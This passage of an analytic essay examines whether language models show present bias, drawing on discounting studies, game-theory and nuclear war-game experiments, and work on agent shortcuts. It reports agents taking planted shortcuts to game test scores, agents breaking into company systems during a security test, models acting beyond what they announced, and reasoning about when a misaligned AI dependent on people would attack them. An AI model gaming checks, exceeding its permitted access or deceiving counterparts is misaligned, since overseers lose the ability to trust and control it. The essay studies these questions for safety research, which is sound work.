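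That is patient by human standards, but much less patient than the models in *EconEvals*, which required only $100.26 to $102.09 for a month's wait. The studies tested different models with different prompts, so the gap doesn't show that any one model is inconsistent, but it does show that a single figure for "the patience of language models" would mean little.

Step-by-step reasoning had no uniform effect either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that it amplified present bias in a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) but made one with 8 billion parameters more patient. The questionnaire can't separate present bias from ordinary impatience, since the smaller reward is always immediate. Reasoning may change which considerations a model brings up, such as the risk of not being paid or the virtue of saving. If it only corrected arithmetic errors, one would expect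 it to push both models towards the same answers.

The same researchers tested whether models use dates sensibly. They offered $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years, and some prompts gave a deadline for the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still chose the larger sum in 47–53% of cases. Its choices depended mostly on the position of the options in the prompt, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

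Of the thirty models given this test, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the deliverable option 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using an all-or-nothing rule that failed at longer deadlines. Such a failure could easily be mistaken for a preference reversal. If a model ignores the dates in a question or applies a crude rule to them, moving the dates may change its answer for reasons unrelated to discounting. A sensible study of reversals would therefore start with a deadline test and drop the models that fail it.

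### Irregular choices and the problem of indifference

An orderly chooser should become more willing to wait as the premium for waiting rises, and less willing as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with a range of rewards and delays, and many of the later rewards were about $25, $55 or $85. The researchers estimated how likely each model was to choose the later reward for each combination of premium and delay. For most models, including several that reason before answering, the estimates did not follow the expected pattern and looked inconsistent with any standard account of discounting.

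This seems to conflict with *EconEvals*, in which all the models except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for consistency, but the two papers measured different things. Fish and colleagues gave each model a long series of questions that differed only in the later sum, which is the easiest setting for consistency. *Sparks of Rationality* required orderly choices as both the sums and the delays varied. A model that applied a rule such as "wait if the gain exceeds one dollar" could pass the first test but would produce an irregular pattern in the second.

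A study of attitudes to risk suggests that such measurements can depend on how the options are presented. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, with almost no circular preferences, and all of them disliked risk. But how strongly a model favoured an option could change when that option was moved to another position in the list, or when a third option was added that was plainly worse than one of the others. The order of a model's preferences stayed fairly stable, and the changes in strength affected its choices only when it was close to indifferent.

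If the order of the options also affects choices over time, it is a problem for measurements of discounting, because a discount curve is made up of points of indifference. Researchers usually present the options in both orders and average the answers, but this can create a false indifference point. A model that always picks the first option will choose the later sum exactly half the time, whatever the sums are, and an analyst who looks only at the average would conclude that it valued the two equally. Researchers should check whether a 50% result comes from a model that wavers or from one that follows the order of the options.

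### Shifting patience from inside the model

Two of the studies changed a model's patience by intervening in its internal computations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded the activations of Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, while it processed pairs of answers to the same question. One answer focused on the short term ("What we can deliver in the next 30 days") and the other on the long term ("What position we want in 10 years"). They subtracted the average activations for short-term answers from the average for long-term ones to get a direction in the space of activations. They then steered the model by adding a multiple of that direction to its activations while it answered new questions.

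In the new questions, a user could take one sum now or another after a delay of between an hour and ten years, and asked the model which to choose. Mráz and Shenk estimated how many times larger the later sum had to be, on average over the delays, before the model recommended waiting.

| Steering | Later sum needed, as a multiple of the sum now | Share of answers that recommended waiting |
|---|---|---|
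| Strongly towards the short term | 8.3 | 36% |
| None | 2.7 | 55% |
| Strongly towards the long term | 1.1 | 80% |

The effect was greatest at long delays. To wait ten years, the model required a reward more than 56 times larger when steered towards the short term than when steered towards the long term. Random directions of the same size had smaller effects, which did not depend consistently on the sign of the steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a weaker effect in Qwen3-4B, where steering raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4 before the model's writing began to deteriorate.

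Neither result isolates a discount function. Mráz and Shenk point out that their long-term answers were also more abstract and strategic than the short-term ones, so the direction may carry some of those qualities too. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered their model towards the short term, its free-form answers took on the tone of emergency triage. The strongest steering was also a large intervention that could have disturbed much else in the model.

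Here too, the smaller sum was always available immediately, which makes it hard to test for preference reversals. Steering might have changed the model's patience at every delay, as lowering δ would, or only the extra weight on immediate money, as lowering β would. The large effect at long delays suggests a change in δ, because a change in β alone would multiply the sum required for waiting by the same factor at every delay. This kind of steering might help developers who want a more patient agent, but it wouldn't necessarily make the agent more consistent.

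### Whose preferences the answers show

In several of these studies, the model was choosing or giving advice on someone else's behalf. Fish and colleagues told it to choose for a user, and Mráz and Shenk wrote their questions as requests for advice. A good adviser considers what the user could earn by investing the $100, and rates of 4–6% a year are roughly what that reasoning would produce. If the rates do come from that reasoning, the answers show what the model treats as sensible financial advice. The model could give the same advice and still take a shortcut in its own task.

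Another result in *EconEvals* supports this reading. When Fish and colleagues added to the prompt that the user wanted decisions consistent with a particular interest rate, the models they tested followed it with 94–100% accuracy. Models can thus apply an exponential discount rate correctly when given one. The rate they use otherwise looks like an assumption about an unknown user, which a single sentence in the prompt can replace.

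Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer. This avoids the problem of choosing for someone else, but it's unclear what $1,000 now means to a system with no bank account and nothing to buy. The model also never waits for the money. People in studies with hypothetical rewards don't either, but they have waited for other things.

Some answers may simply repeat what the model has read about people. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave a model a list of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a gradually shrinking sum in one week. The model switched to the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. It wrote that its choice reflected a common pattern in which people discount hyperbolically. A similar explanation referred to how "humans tend to value" smaller,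 immediate rewards.

A model trained on hundreds of accounts of hyperbolic discounting could reproduce the pattern in any question that resembles a psychology experiment. It could also avoid the pattern because its training data describes it as a mistake. In either case, its answers would not predict what it does when a shortcut appears in the middle of a coding task, which looks nothing like a choice between $20 and $50. A researcher could test whether the model is repeating its training data by presenting the same trade-off in an unfamiliar form, such as machine time or storage space, and checking whether the answers change.

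### Whether any of the preferences reverse

A test for preference reversal has to delay both rewards by the same amount. A study that always offers the smaller reward immediately can only infer a reversal from a discounting formula fitted to the choices. Glautier and colleagues found this inference unreliable in people. It is no more reliable for language models, whose discount curves could come from applying simple interest, using round numbers, or adding a fixed amount for the inconvenience of waiting.

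The most direct test in this literature is part of a benchmark of textbook biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024). The test gives models two versions of a choice between a smaller reward and a larger, later one. In the first version, the smaller reward is immediate. In the second, both rewards are a long way off, with the same delay between them. Models answer on a seven-point scale, and the benchmark counts a model as a hyperbolic discounter if it chooses the smaller reward in the first version and the larger one in the second.

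This is a proper front-end delay test, and it can catch a reversal that the other designs would miss. With only two distances, though, it can't distinguish hyperbolic from quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A model that answers somewhat randomly will sometimes show the pattern by chance, so researchers also need to know how often it shows the opposite pattern. And because this pair of questions is a standard illustration of hyperbolic discounting, the test is especially vulnerable to models reciting an answer from their training data.

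Front-end delay tests should nevertheless be more informative about language models than about people, whose patience may change between the plan and the choice. A model's network stays the same until its developers update it, so if the model receives the same question in new sessions in March and April, with nothing to reveal the date, its answers can differ only by chance. Time invariance therefore holds almost automatically, and by Halevy's theorem a model that passes a front-end delay test in new sessions will also be time-consistent across them.

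The same network may choose differently on Friday than on Tuesday if the sessions differ. An agent in the middle of a long task has pages of its own earlier work in its context, perhaps including a growing backlog or a series of failures. A front-end delay test at the start of an empty session doesn't cover that case, which is the one that matters for sudden defection.

### The experiment that is missing

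An experiment that could settle the matter would need two parts. The first would keep the time between two rewards fixed, vary the delay before the sooner one, and measure how large the later reward must be for the model to wait. Suppose three agents each require 110 points in thirty days to give up 100 now. The amounts they require would diverge as both rewards moved further into the future. In the table, the quasi-hyperbolic agent has a β of about 0.93 and the hyperbolic agent has a k of 0.0033 per day.

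| Days until the 100 points are due | Exponential agent wants | Quasi-hyperbolic agent wants | Hyperbolic agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 110 | 102 | 110 |
| 30 | 110 | 102 | 109 |
| 365 | 110 | 102 | 105 |

A model that applies simple interest only to the gap between the rewards would match the exponential agent. A model that responds only to the word "now" would match the quasi-hyperbolic agent, so some of the questions should use calendar dates instead. The trouble of collecting a delayed payment would also make a model match the quasi-hyperbolic agent, because it applies only to the later reward when the sooner one is available now, but to both when both are delayed. The experimenter could remove this effect by having both rewards arrive automatically.

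The table also shows why a test needs more than two distances. A test that compared zero days with thirty would easily detect the quasi-hyperbolic agent but would probably miss the hyperbolic one, whose threshold moves by only one point over that range. The hyperbolic agent would reverse its choice for a later reward of 107, but the experimenter would see this only by including distances of several months.

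In the second part, the model would face the choice during a long task. For example, it might run a simulated business for 100 steps, with its score as the reward. At step 60, it could close a project and take 50 points, or continue and receive 100 points at step 70. At step 1, the experimenter would describe this choice in full, including the state of the business at step 60, and ask what the model would do. The model would then face the choice at step 60 exactly as described. If it had planned to wait but took the 50 points, new information could not explain the change.

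Asking a model about its plan could affect the result, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it to stay consistent. There is no good way around this with people, but with a language model the experimenter can copy the session at step 1, ask the copy about its plan, and let the original continue without seeing the question. The experimenter can do the same at steps 20, 40 and 59. If the copies begin to favour the 50 points some way before step 60, the model is behaving like a hyperbolic discounter. If even the copy from step 59 plans to wait but the original takes the points a step later, the model's behaviour is quasi-hyperbolic.

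Some reversals would still occur by chance. If a model had no present bias and chose to wait 80% of the time each time it was asked, then in about 32 of 200 runs it would plan to wait but take the 50 points, and in about 32 others it would plan to take the points but wait. Present bias would make the first kind of reversal much more common than the second, as it did in the snack experiment.

The experimenter would also need to rule out the possibility that a model takes the 50 points because it reasonably doubts that the task will last until step 70 or that it can complete the project. Guaranteeing both and saying so in the instructions would help, though the model might not believe it. Another group of runs could start at step 60 with a summary of the same business, which would keep the reward just as near but remove the long history. If only the models with the long history took the points,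 something in that history, such as a run of setbacks, would be the cause rather than the nearness of the reward.

How the experiment defines a delay would also matter. The experimenter could run versions of the task in which the 100 points arrive ten steps later, ten simulated days later, or in a later session. A reversal seems most likely in the last version because, as an earlier section argued, ordinary training leaves the most room for present bias between sessions.

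Finally, a negative result would mean little unless the experiment could detect a bias known to be there. Buchanan and Foster showed that developers can fine-tune an open model (train it further on selected examples) to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. Researchers could try the same with a quasi-hyperbolic discount function, training a model to choose with a β of 0.5 in questions about money. If that model then abandoned its plans in the simulated business, this would show that the experiment can detect present bias and that a bias learned from questionnaires carries over to an agent's own work. If it kept to its plans, questionnaire results, including the reassuring ones in *EconEvals*, would be a poor guide to how agents behave.

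## Sudden defection by language models in games, simulations and agent tests

In several recent experiments, language models that switched from cooperation to defection seem to have responded to how much of the game was left or to what they had concluded about the other player. All of the results can be explained without present bias. The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting it, because they did not ask models privately, well in advance, what they would do, and did not vary how long the payoffs took to arrive.

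### A shorter future in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments with the payoffs from the opening section (5, 3, 1 and 0). The models played each other and ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and the Grim Strategy. Each match had a set probability of ending after each round, and the prompt gave the models this probability and the moves so far. Strategies that scored well had more copies in the next phase. The models wrote a short rationale for each of their almost 32,000 decisions.

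The table shows the cooperation rates of two of the models at three ending probabilities. It also shows how many points a player who doesn't discount should expect to lose by defecting against a partner that never forgives, in exchange for a gain of 2 points.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Expected loss from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
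| 10% | 18 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 6 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated when the future was worth more than the 2 points and defected when it was worth less. A player with consistent preferences would do the same, and would say so beforehand. A present-biased player would also defect at 75%, and at 25% too if its β were below one third. Gemini's choices therefore show no sign of a strong bias, though they don't rule out a mild one. It is also unclear whether the next round counts as a delay for a model whose goal is the total score.

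Gemini's rationales support the idea that it reasoned about the horizon. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the rationales. In the 75% tournament, the classifiers agreed that 146 of Gemini's rationales mentioned how long the match might last, and Gemini cooperated in only one of those cases. In that case, it had miscalculated the match's average length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Its cooperation was consistent with that mistake, because four rounds is the average when the chance of ending is 25%, and Gemini usually cooperated at that chance.

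GPT-4o mini responded in the opposite way. When the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, it became more likely to return to cooperation after defecting successfully (from 33% to 56% of the time) and slightly more likely to forgive a partner that had exploited it. At 75% it cooperated almost always, and its copies had disappeared by the third phase. In one rationale, it mentioned the 75% chance of ending, then cooperated because this "could foster trust". Mentioning the horizon is therefore poor evidence that a model gave it much weight. The evidence for Gemini is stronger because its choices changed too.

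Gemini's behaviour changed between tournaments, so none of this is a sudden defection. When the chance of ending was 10%, it cooperated 99.2% of the time after a round in which both players had cooperated. At that rate, a run of cooperation would have about a 45% chance of lasting another hundred rounds. A break would look sudden to a supervisor, but a small constant tendency to defect could produce it. Finding present bias would require checking whether the breaks came when the gain from defecting was unusually large, which isn't possible in this game because the gain was always the same.

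### Random and fixed endings

In Dal Bó's laboratory test, described in the opening section, people cooperated more when each round might lead to another than when they knew the length of the game. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, ran a version of this experiment on six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and compared the models' results with the human ones. Each game of random length had the same expected length as one of the fixed-length games.

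| Expected number of rounds | People cooperating, random ending | People cooperating, fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% |

Backward induction, or just knowing that nobody can punish a defection in the final round, is a good explanation for why people cooperated so much less when they knew which round was last. Present bias could lower cooperation in both columns, but it doesn't explain that drop.

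The models also cooperated more when future rounds were possible. But Zheng and colleagues found that the models applied such rules more rigidly than people did and were less sensitive to changes in the game. Newer models may react more strongly to a known ending, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's study.

### A defection that follows a conclusion

A model can also defect abruptly when nothing about the ending has changed. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026), a small open model with 14 billion parameters played 250 games against five kinds of fixed opponent. Each game lasted thirty rounds, but the prompt stated only that there was a good chance of another round. The model saw the payoffs and the last ten rounds, and had to infer what kind of opponent it faced.

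In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in every remaining round. The outward behavior looks very much like the invoice agent's lapse.

Das and Dube traced how such decisions form. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, they asked it two multiple-choice questions, about what kind of opponent it was facing and whether it would cooperate or defect, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. In round 14 of a game against the same kind of opponent, the model initially leaned towards cooperation and spent about ten sentences restating the rules. It then went through the history several times and corrected itself. Around the 34th sentence, it concluded that the opponent had always cooperated, whatever the model had done. The probability of defecting rose steeply within about five more sentences and stayed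 high.

Across the games, the model's belief also settled before its choice of action. Its belief settled at a median of 40% of the way through its reasoning against opponents that always cooperated, and 29% against those that always defected. Its choice of action settled at about 98%.

This resembles an agent that finds an opening, one of the cases in the diagnostic table in the section on other causes of defection. Defecting against a partner that never retaliates earns 5 points instead of 3 in every remaining round. A time-consistent player could truthfully have said in round 1 that it would defect if it learned that its partner never retaliates, and its defection would be sudden only because it learned this suddenly.

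The first defection can also be hard to undo, even with a forgiving partner. A tit-for-tat partner returned each of the model's defections, and the visible history filled up with mutual defection. The model increasingly mistook its partner for one that always defects, and so kept defecting. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying a tit-for-tat partner, it had identified the partner correctly earlier in the same round's reasoning.

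These results also suggest that the amount of reasoning can confound tests of whether a model keeps to its plans. A model's leaning can change a lot as it reasons within a single round. If an experimenter asks for a plan as a one-word answer, then later lets the model reason at length before it chooses, the plan and the choice may differ because of the extra reasoning rather than because the reward is closer. The model should get the same room to reason both times.

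Reading a model's written reasoning might not be enough to find the cause of a defection. Das and Dube also examined the model's activations and found that, in one round against tit-for-tat, the idea of exploitation appeared about 600 tokens before the written reasoning mentioned it. These results come from a single small model playing very simple opponents, so larger models may reach their decisions differently.

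### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

The most dramatic switch from restraint to attack comes from a war game in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

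On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, with both sides acting simultaneously. Payne scored the thirty possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but did not show the models the scores. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory won.

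| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the highest level reached | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |
| Share of games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Share of games won against other models | 0% | 75% |

The simulation sometimes raised a nuclear action to a higher level by accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times after choosing a less severe action. Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed between the two conditions, with a median of about 850 in both.

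In one game, GPT-5.2 faced Gemini in a scenario that had a 20-turn deadline and described defeat as the end of the regime. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it announced several tactical nuclear strikes, and this time it chose them. Gemini, which could not see that announcement until the turn was over, had predicted an all-out conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not following through.

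The strike departed from GPT-5.2's record but matched its announcement, so the model didn't promise restraint on that turn and then break the promise. GPT-5.2 explained privately that it aimed to force a halt before turn 20. Across all its games, its actions matched its announcements about three quarters of the time, and when they differed, it more often did less than it had announced.

Claude Sonnet 4 was much less candid. At low levels of escalation its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the range that included the first use of nuclear weapons it went further than announced in 70% of cases. On turn 40 of one game, it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward but threatened the other side's cities. This gap is better described as deception, which the game's rules allowed. It can't be a preference reversal, because Claude made the announcement and chose the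 action on the same turn.

A deadline can make a restrained player turn aggressive even if its preferences are consistent over time. Suppose a losing side has a 5% chance of recovering on each turn of restraint, a strike wins 40% of the time whenever it comes, and the other side can't win first. On the last turn, restraint offers a 5% chance and a strike 40%, so the side strikes. On any earlier turn, it does better to wait, because it can still strike later. With twenty turns to go, a player that waits and strikes only on the last turn has a 77% chance of winning, compared with 40% for striking at once. With no deadline, it would never strike. This player gives every turn the same weight and could announce its whole plan on turn 1.

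The explanation fits the strike on turn 19 of 20. It also fits another game, in which GPT-5.2 was far behind Claude on turn 11 of 12 and won with a sudden threat against Claude's cities. Two other facts fit less well. The open-ended games also had a known deadline, turn 40, yet GPT-5.2 never went above 450 in any of them. In one of these games, against its own copy, neither side did more than hint at nuclear weapons over all 40 turns, although one was slowly losing ground. In a different scenario, GPT-5.2 issued its final nuclear warning on turn 5, ten turns before the deadline.

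The wording of the scenarios may account for both. The scenario with the turn-5 warning stated that the enemy was about to launch a first strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The one about regime survival told the leaders to consider every option. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time from that of content. The case that best isolates the deadline is a competition for mineral deposits, with a 15-turn limit and no mention of national destruction. GPT-5.2 reached 450 to 725 there, higher than in most of its open-ended games but lower than in most of the scenarios that threatened its survival. Both the deadlines and the stakes described in the prompt probably mattered.

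Payne suspects that OpenAI's training against harmful answers gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could exceed. He can't check this from outside the company. If he is right, the threshold works like the one in the repeated game from earlier sections. An agent with a stable threshold is time-consistent, even if its behaviour surprises an opponent who has only seen it face small temptations.

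Present bias adds little to this explanation, though the games can't rule it out. On turn 19, the benefit and costs of striking were equally close in time, so extra weight on the present would not have favoured either. The models announced their intentions for the current turn and made conditional statements of resolve, but they were addressing an enemy, so these announcements are poor evidence of what they really planned. The copying method from the previous section would give a better test. If a copy made at turn 5 were told in full about the position on turn 19 and privately said that it would strike, the later strike would have followed an earlier plan.

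### How fragile the results are

Two studies support the objection that models' choices in games depend so much on trivial details of the prompt that none of these patterns means anything.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prompt described the player as strategic and out to maximise its payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table, all with the same meaning. With 30 runs per format, GPT-5.2's cooperation rate differed by as much as 76 percentage points between two formats. The same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.

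This matters for Payne's war games because GPT-5.2 also played in them, and his scenarios differed by far more than layout. Payne points out that each model played both countries and kept its own style in either role. That is some reassurance about the roles, but it doesn't show that the effect of a deadline would persist if the scenarios were reworded. GPT-5.2 also played only a handful of games of each kind, too few to average out such differences.

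This objection applies less to the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave the models identical prompts apart from the termination probability and the history of moves, so layout can't explain why Gemini stopped cooperating when the probability rose to 75%. Still, its cooperation fell by about 75 points, and a change of layout shifted GPT-5.2's results by roughly as much. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once, with one wording. Ye and colleagues would presumably want several wordings before accepting that Gemini reasons about the future in general.

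Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one nuclear decision in four languages. Each model advised a country in the tenth and last round of a board game. The country had armed its weapons, the enemy had none, and a launch would win the game at once. The country was losing badly in one version, level with the enemy in another, and about to win anyway in the third. Touchent ran each combination of model, version and language 30 times.

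| Launch rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Level | 93% | 17% | 100% | 93% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

The payoffs, the history and the time remaining were the same in every language, so no discount function could explain the difference in Claude's answers. The language it reasoned in seems to have mattered most. In the winning version, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised Claude's launch rate from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the moral harm of a launch, which was not in the prompt.

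This is the cue-following policy described earlier. It shows that if an experimenter changed the wording along with the dates, a response to the wording could easily be mistaken for time preference.

GPT-5.2 behaved almost the same in every language, but this is weak evidence that its aggression near the end of a game is robust. Touchent found that it launched in nearly every run, which left little for language to change. The result does limit what can be concluded from GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's open-ended games. GPT-5.2 launched even when it was already winning, in a final round with no possible retaliation and with an instruction that its leaders expected to win.

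A model whose behavior is fragile may still take the future into account, but an experimenter should compare the effect of a deadline with the effects of changes that shouldn't matter, such as rewording. One could write the same crisis in ten ways, run each with and without a deadline, and see whether the deadline raised escalation in nearly all of them. If it did so in only two or three, the wording would be the better explanation.

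### Shortcuts by agents at work

An agent doing a job usually has no opponent to betray, so the closest equivalent to defection is taking a shortcut that earns the score without doing the work. In the data-modelling tests by Prasad and colleagues, described in the opening section, Claude Opus 4.6 used a planted shortcut in about three quarters of its runs and GPT-5.4 in half. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

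Choosing such a shortcut is weak evidence of how an agent discounts. If the score arrives at the end of the task either way, a patient agent has as much reason to take the shortcut as an impatient one. The same is true of the vending-machine agent's decision to keep the refund.

Present bias can contribute only if the shortcut brings an early reward and a later penalty. The penalty is normally a loss of trust or a shutdown after the test ends, which the score doesn't include. An agent whose horizon ends with the task gives such penalties no weight at any point. It would take the shortcut and, if it answered truthfully, would have said so at the start. Its choice would come from a short horizon, not from a change of mind as the reward approached.

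A simpler explanation is that the models learned to take shortcuts in training, which *Coding or Cheating?* suggests may have happened in leading coding models. The money questions in the previous section also give little support to present bias as the cause. Even on the reading most favorable to that explanation, the answers implied a bias far too mild to produce shortcuts in half or more of an agent's runs.

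An agent that usually takes shortcuts can still have a long clean record, because opportunities may be rare. If one task in a thousand offers a usable shortcut, and an agent takes three quarters of them, about one such agent in ten would get through 3,000 tasks without taking one. But the agent would have had the same disposition from the start, and a test with planted shortcuts could have revealed it within a few runs.

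Three changes to such a test could help distinguish the two explanations.

| Change to the test | An agent with present bias | An agent with a trained habit |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut's payoff arrives in a later session, along with its costs | Uses the shortcut less | Uses it about as often |
| The shortcut gains nothing, and the agent knows it | Has no reason to use it | May still use it |
| The task looks unlike anything in training, but the gain is as close and as large | Uses it about as often | Uses it less |

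The first test works only if the agent cares about later sessions. If it doesn't, delaying the payoff removes any reason to take the shortcut, and a patient agent with a short horizon would also stop using it. The experimenter could check this by seeing whether the agent ever accepts a small loss now for a gain in a later session.

Training could also have produced present bias itself. An agent that had often earned reward by taking whatever was available, in tasks where waiting never earned more, might learn a general preference for near rewards and pass up a larger, later one in an unfamiliar task. Prasad and colleagues' results don't distinguish this from a narrow habit of exploiting faulty checks, because the shortcut in their tasks gave the higher visible score and waiting earned no larger reward. A test could distinguish the two by giving the honest solution the higher visible score,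 making the agent work longer for it, and varying how far off both scores were.

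## What time inconsistency does to the argument that a dependent AI will hold back

An AI that needs people to keep it running has a reason not to attack them, whether or not it cares about them. Samuel Butler, discussed in the opening section, had this idea in 1863. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* quotes the sentence in which he supposed that machines would treat us kindly because their existence is as "dependent upon ours as ours is upon the lower animals". The comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because people treat many of the animals they depend on badly.

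Applied to a misaligned AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The AI needs people for power, chips and repairs.
2. Attacking people would destroy that support.
3. The AI's goals reach far enough into the future for the loss to matter to it.
4. The AI gives the loss its full weight every time it makes a choice.

Most published versions of the argument focus on the AI's need for people and what it would lose by attacking them. AI Impacts, a research group, warns that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself too. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* suggests measuring the risk to the AI by how often data centres, optical networks and power plants need a person to step in. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses game theory and evolutionary biology to predict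 that such a system would cooperate with people or avoid them. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, the blogger apxhard expects a self-aware AI to be "highly conservative, cautious", which assumes that the AI gives full weight to its future.

The most formal version comes from Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. He imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, cares nothing for human welfare, and is too strong for people to punish or escape. It can take a moderate share of their zinc every year, worth T. Or it can take everything, which brings S once but only s in each later year, because ruined people produce less. Rearranged, his condition for taking the moderate share is

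δ(T − s) / (1 − δ) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the value of the income the superintelligence would lose by taking everything, and the right side is the immediate gain. Suppose T is 12, S is 100, s is 2 and δ is 0.95 a year. The lost income is worth 190 and the gain is 88, so the superintelligence holds back. With a β of 0.4, the lost income is worth only 76 in the year of the choice, which is less than 88, so the superintelligence takes everything, although a year earlier it would have planned not to.

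Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. This is a reason to expect a high δ, which does help a present-biased agent hold back. At δ = 0.99 the lost income is worth 990, or 396 after multiplying by β, so the superintelligence refuses the gain of 88. But it would still plan to refuse a gain of 500 and then take it once it was available.

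*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* avoids the problem because it doesn't assume that AI systems weigh present gains against future losses. After a shared failure in its model, people preferentially restore the AI lineages that have helped them, and those lineages spread. Natural selection could therefore also remove lineages prone to harmful lapses, but only after the lapses had happened.

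### How long the dependence lasts, and what it protects

Time inconsistency matters to this argument only if the other premises hold, and each has problems. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI will need people. Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand their own population without people within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands or run cheaply without frequent repairs, and he notes that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory isn't written down.

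An AI might also need people's labour without needing their goodwill. Cotra and Lee discuss a society where an AI makes the decisions and directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this is possible in theory a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he doubts that people would accept it. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI that still relied on human workers could gain power by influencing leaders, paying people or hacking infrastructure. The AI could keep its repair crews after an attack of this kind.

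Other AIs may not care about the loss at all. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes possible systems that care only about the return on a single action. The prospect of losing power next year would not deter such a system, which could attack without ever changing its mind.

### A loss that arrives late

Where the other premises hold, the claim that the AI gives the loss full weight is fragile, because the loss comes late. If people stopped maintaining a data centre, it would keep running until the fuel or spare parts ran out, so an AI that attacked would get its gain before it suffered the loss.

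Suppose an attack brings an immediate gain and the machines fail 100 days later. When a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.25 per day considers the attack a year ahead, it gives the loss 79% of the weight it gives the gain. On the day of the attack, it gives the loss only 4%. An exponential agent with δ = 0.999 per day gives the loss 90% both times.

A quasi-hyperbolic agent reacts less strongly to the extra 100 days, because β reduces every later loss by the same proportion. With a β of 0.988, which one reading of the money experiments gave for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the agent would break its plan only if the gain came within about 1% of the loss. A bias that mild barely weakens the dependence argument. A β of 0.4 or a steeply hyperbolic discount curve would weaken it much more.

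### Badly prepared attempts

Impulsive attempts should be less dangerous than patient ones. In the earlier example with 40 points at stake, the present-biased agent attacks when its odds of success are half what it had planned to wait for, whereas a patient agent whose odds are rising quickly might wait until they reach 90%. Present bias also discourages preparation, because the work comes now and the benefit later. If preparing means giving up 10 points today for a later gain of 18, an agent with β = 0.5 values the gain at 9 and puts the work off, perhaps indefinitely.

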